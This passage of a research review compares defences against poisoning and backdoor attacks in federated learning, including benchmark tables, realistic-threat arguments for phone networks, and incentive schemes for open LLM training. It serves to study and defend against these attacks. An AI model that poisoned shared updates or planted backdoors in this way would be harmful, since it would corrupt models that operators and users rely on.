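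The table shows some of the results. The accuracy figures are averages over eight model poisoning attacks under FedSGD. The last column covers seven attacks, most of which plant backdoors, and is averaged over both algorithms and both ways of dividing the data. DnC removes the updates that lie furthest along the direction in which the updates vary most. FLAME clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise.

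| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% | 57.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% | 62.2% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 54.5% |
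| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 17.9% |

FLTrust kept the highest accuracy in all four settings and was the only defence to stay above 85% on non-IID digits. Its root data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which gave it an advantage. It still let backdoors through on CIFAR-10 almost half the time. Multi-Krum blocked most of those backdoors, but did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning when the data were non-IID. An operator who worries about both kinds of attack therefore cannot choose a defence from one ranking alone.

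The ranking of attacks also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, random noise and Fang and colleagues' attack did the most damage, each lowering average accuracy from 71% to about 50%. *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy only to 70%, although it was one of the most harmful attacks on MNIST. Some attacks were far stronger on uneven (non-IID) data. Under FedSGD on MNIST, average accuracy under the Min-Max attack was 87% with IID data and 28% with non-IID data.

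Zhang and colleagues averaged the success of random noise over all the defences, including several that noise defeats easily. Its high average does not mean that noise is the best attack against any particular defence, so the result need not contradict Khan and colleagues, who call noise simplistic.

The share of malicious clients also matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy fell by about 35% under Krum but by only about 1% under FLTrust and DnC.

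The benchmark shares some of the weaknesses that Khan and colleagues criticise. It uses two image datasets, all clients take part in every round, and most of its attacks do not adapt to the defence they face. Unsuitable settings may explain some of the poor results. For example, Krum with bucketing averaged 38.5% on MNIST, far below plain averaging, although Karimireddy and colleagues had found that bucketing helped Krum. Another defence, FoolsGold, failed to run on CIFAR-10.

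### Could an attacker poison a phone network?

Even an accurate benchmark does not test whether an attacker could control enough clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that on large phone networks an attacker usually could not. They simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round, and gave the attacker the largest shares of clients they consider realistic. The table gives the accuracy they report for plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

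| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. The discrepancy matters because a loss of 9 or 10 points from 0.01% of clients would be serious.

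Plain averaging also looks safer in these tests than it would be in a large system. The model poisoning attack multiplies its update by an enormous number, so the model is ruined as soon as the server picks one malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that reached 80% and then collapsed would count as 80%. This is a fair measure if the operator notices the collapse and returns to an earlier version, but training cannot continue normally until the operator blocks the attack.

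Malicious clients appear sooner when the server picks more clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, at least one malicious client appears in about 0.5% of rounds. If the server picks 5,000, the upper end of the typical range, this rises to 39%.

Norm clipping largely removes this danger. Among 5,000 equally weighted clients, one malicious client can move the average by at most 1/5,000 of the clipping limit. In the experiments, clipping kept the loss below 1 point in nearly all cases, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the loss stayed below 5 points. Clipping also needs little computation, whereas the computation Krum needs grows with the square of the number of clients. The evidence therefore supports using clipping in a large network much more strongly than using plain averaging.

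Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language task whose clients were 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Fang and colleagues' attack badly damaged plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, but did no damage when fewer than 5% were (another passage gives the limit as 2%). The two papers share two authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so they are not fully independent.

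Both results concern general damage, so they do not show that phone networks are safe from backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences.

#### Replies from later attacks

Later papers challenge the assumption that an attacker can control only a few clients. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the PoisonedFL attack, set the number of fake clients at 20% of the genuine ones. In a network of a billion phones, that would be 200 million fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator blocks fake accounts, and argue that an operator who cannot do so should fix that before using federated learning. The success of PoisonedFL shows how much depends on blocking fake accounts, but it does not show that an attacker could get 200 million of them past the operator's checks.

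Mouri and colleagues, whose XFED attack relies on malware instead, cite real cases of malware that spread silently. These cases show that an attacker can infect many devices unnoticed, but not that anyone would use those devices to poison a shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords, committing advertising fraud or demanding ransoms. An employee who could alter the app on a tenth of all phones could probably control the server too, and would then not need to poison updates.

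Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, side mostly with the sceptics. They tested about 15 attacks on image, text and tabular data, with 1–10% of clients malicious. Attackers could not see honest clients' updates or magnify their own, and devices differed in speed and connection quality. In these tests, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that had looked strong in idealised tests lost their effect or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy.

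Random selection of clients explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. One particular client has a 0.001% chance of being picked in five consecutive rounds, and they argue from this that attacking in five consecutive rounds is almost impossible. However, if 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one of them is picked in all five rounds is about 13%.

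Their simulated system also had only 100 clients, so a single malicious client makes up 1% of the total, a hundred times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. The results show that common assumptions exaggerate the threat from many attacks, but they do not measure the risk to a network of a billion phones.

### Hospitals, vehicles and sensors

Small groups lack the protection that comes from size, because a malicious member takes part in every round. Clipping limits the size of each update, but the member can still push the model in the same direction round after round.

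Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a group of 50 organisations, each of which trained on data from many users. Poisoned data from a small share of those users had no effect, even with plain averaging. The researchers did not test model poisoning in this setting because they think contracts and professional security make it impractical. An attacker would have to stay inside an organisation's systems, whereas large data breaches are usually brief and attackers only steal information.

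But a backdoor attack by model replacement can work in a single round, and a dishonest member does not need to break in. The risk in a small group therefore depends on its members' security and incentives, which simulations of aggregation rules do not measure.

Vehicles and sensors may belong to many owners who have no contract with one another, but an attacker still has to compromise the devices one by one to poison their updates. Jamming needs no compromised devices, and a jammer can reach devices that share a small area and a radio band more easily than phones scattered across a country. Jamming may therefore be the easier attack on such networks, although the large accuracy losses reported for it come from simulations.

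### What deployed systems use

Chen and colleagues also listed the protections in 14 software platforms for federated learning, including nine from industry. Eleven offered no defence against poisoning. IBM's platform included Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source platform Flower included Krum and Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming. Operators may add other defences or not use the ones included, but the list suggests that few use the complex defences that researchers propose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the defences' complexity and cost.

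A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that attacks are rare, because both general damage to a model and backdoors can go unnoticed.

Some open projects now train language models on strangers' computers and use a blockchain to pay the owners. They mainly aim to pool computing power rather than keep data private, but like federated learning, they must judge updates from people they do not know. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a payment system on the Bittensor blockchain. Anyone could help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters and earn tokens with real value.

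Gauntlet first quickly checks whether a participant is online, reliable and synchronised with the others. It then measures the model's loss before and after applying the participant's update. A drop from 3.00 to 2.98, for example, counts as a contribution of 0.02. A rating system tracks how participants compare over time, and another check looks for participants who copy others' work. The finished model was competitive with others trained for the same number of steps.

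This is stronger evidence that such a system can work with real participants and real money than a simulation would be. But one cannot tell from a good final model how many participants tried to poison it, or whether anyone planted a backdoor.

Payments can also encourage unhelpful behaviour when no one is attacking the system. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), an earlier Bittensor project paid only the participant with the best model, which encouraged people to keep good models to themselves. IOTA instead has participants train one model together and pays each contributor.

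Penalties for breaking the rules are less well tested than payments for contributing. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a blockchain system that pays contributors and can take deposits from those who break its rules. Its developers have checked the individual functions but have not yet run the system on a public network with hostile participants.

### What a convincing test would include

A defence paper should start with data that resemble the intended use. Khan and colleagues recommend datasets with natural differences between clients, such as FEMNIST or Stack Overflow, and more than one kind of task. Results for plain averaging and norm clipping, with and without an attack, would show how much the new defence adds.

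A paper should report results for several shares of malicious clients, including realistic ones, and count how many malicious clients took part, because a test may include none. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, a run of 100 rounds has a 61% chance of including no malicious client. Researchers can avoid this by running more rounds or by simulating the rare rounds in which attackers appear.

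A defence should be tested against an attacker that knows how it works and can choose its attack in response. Earlier robust rules failed against attacks that their inventors had not tried. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, showed that several recent rules based on clipping and filtering are also vulnerable to attacks designed for them. A defence that learns during training should be tested both against an attacker that keeps learning too and against one that waits until the defence has stopped adapting.

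A single score from the last round is not enough to judge a defence. Chen and colleagues propose averaging the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it varies. If the rate alternates between 10% and 90%, the defence could look either excellent or useless in the last round. The average would be 50%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A paper evaluating a defence should also report results for individual clients and classes, the share of honest updates rejected, and the variation between repeated runs.

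Papers that propose a defence should report its running time in the same tables. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, while DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long. Papers should also state whether the defence needs root data, clients known to be honest or access to individual updates. If the defence combines several parts, such as a filter, a learned policy and a ledger, researchers should test it with each part removed in turn.

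A convincing test of jamming needs real radios. The 5G experiment by Shuvo and colleagues is a start, but it had only three clients and jammed only uplinks. A fuller trial would use dozens of devices, some moving, in a shielded area where the interference cannot disrupt other people's networks. It would jam uplinks and downlinks separately and let the radios resend lost data as they normally do. The jammer should be able to listen and follow devices when they change channels. In some runs, a few clients should also send poisoned updates. The researchers should report the jammer's power and position, the share of updates that arrived late or not at all, the time per round and the final accuracy, so that others can repeat the trial.
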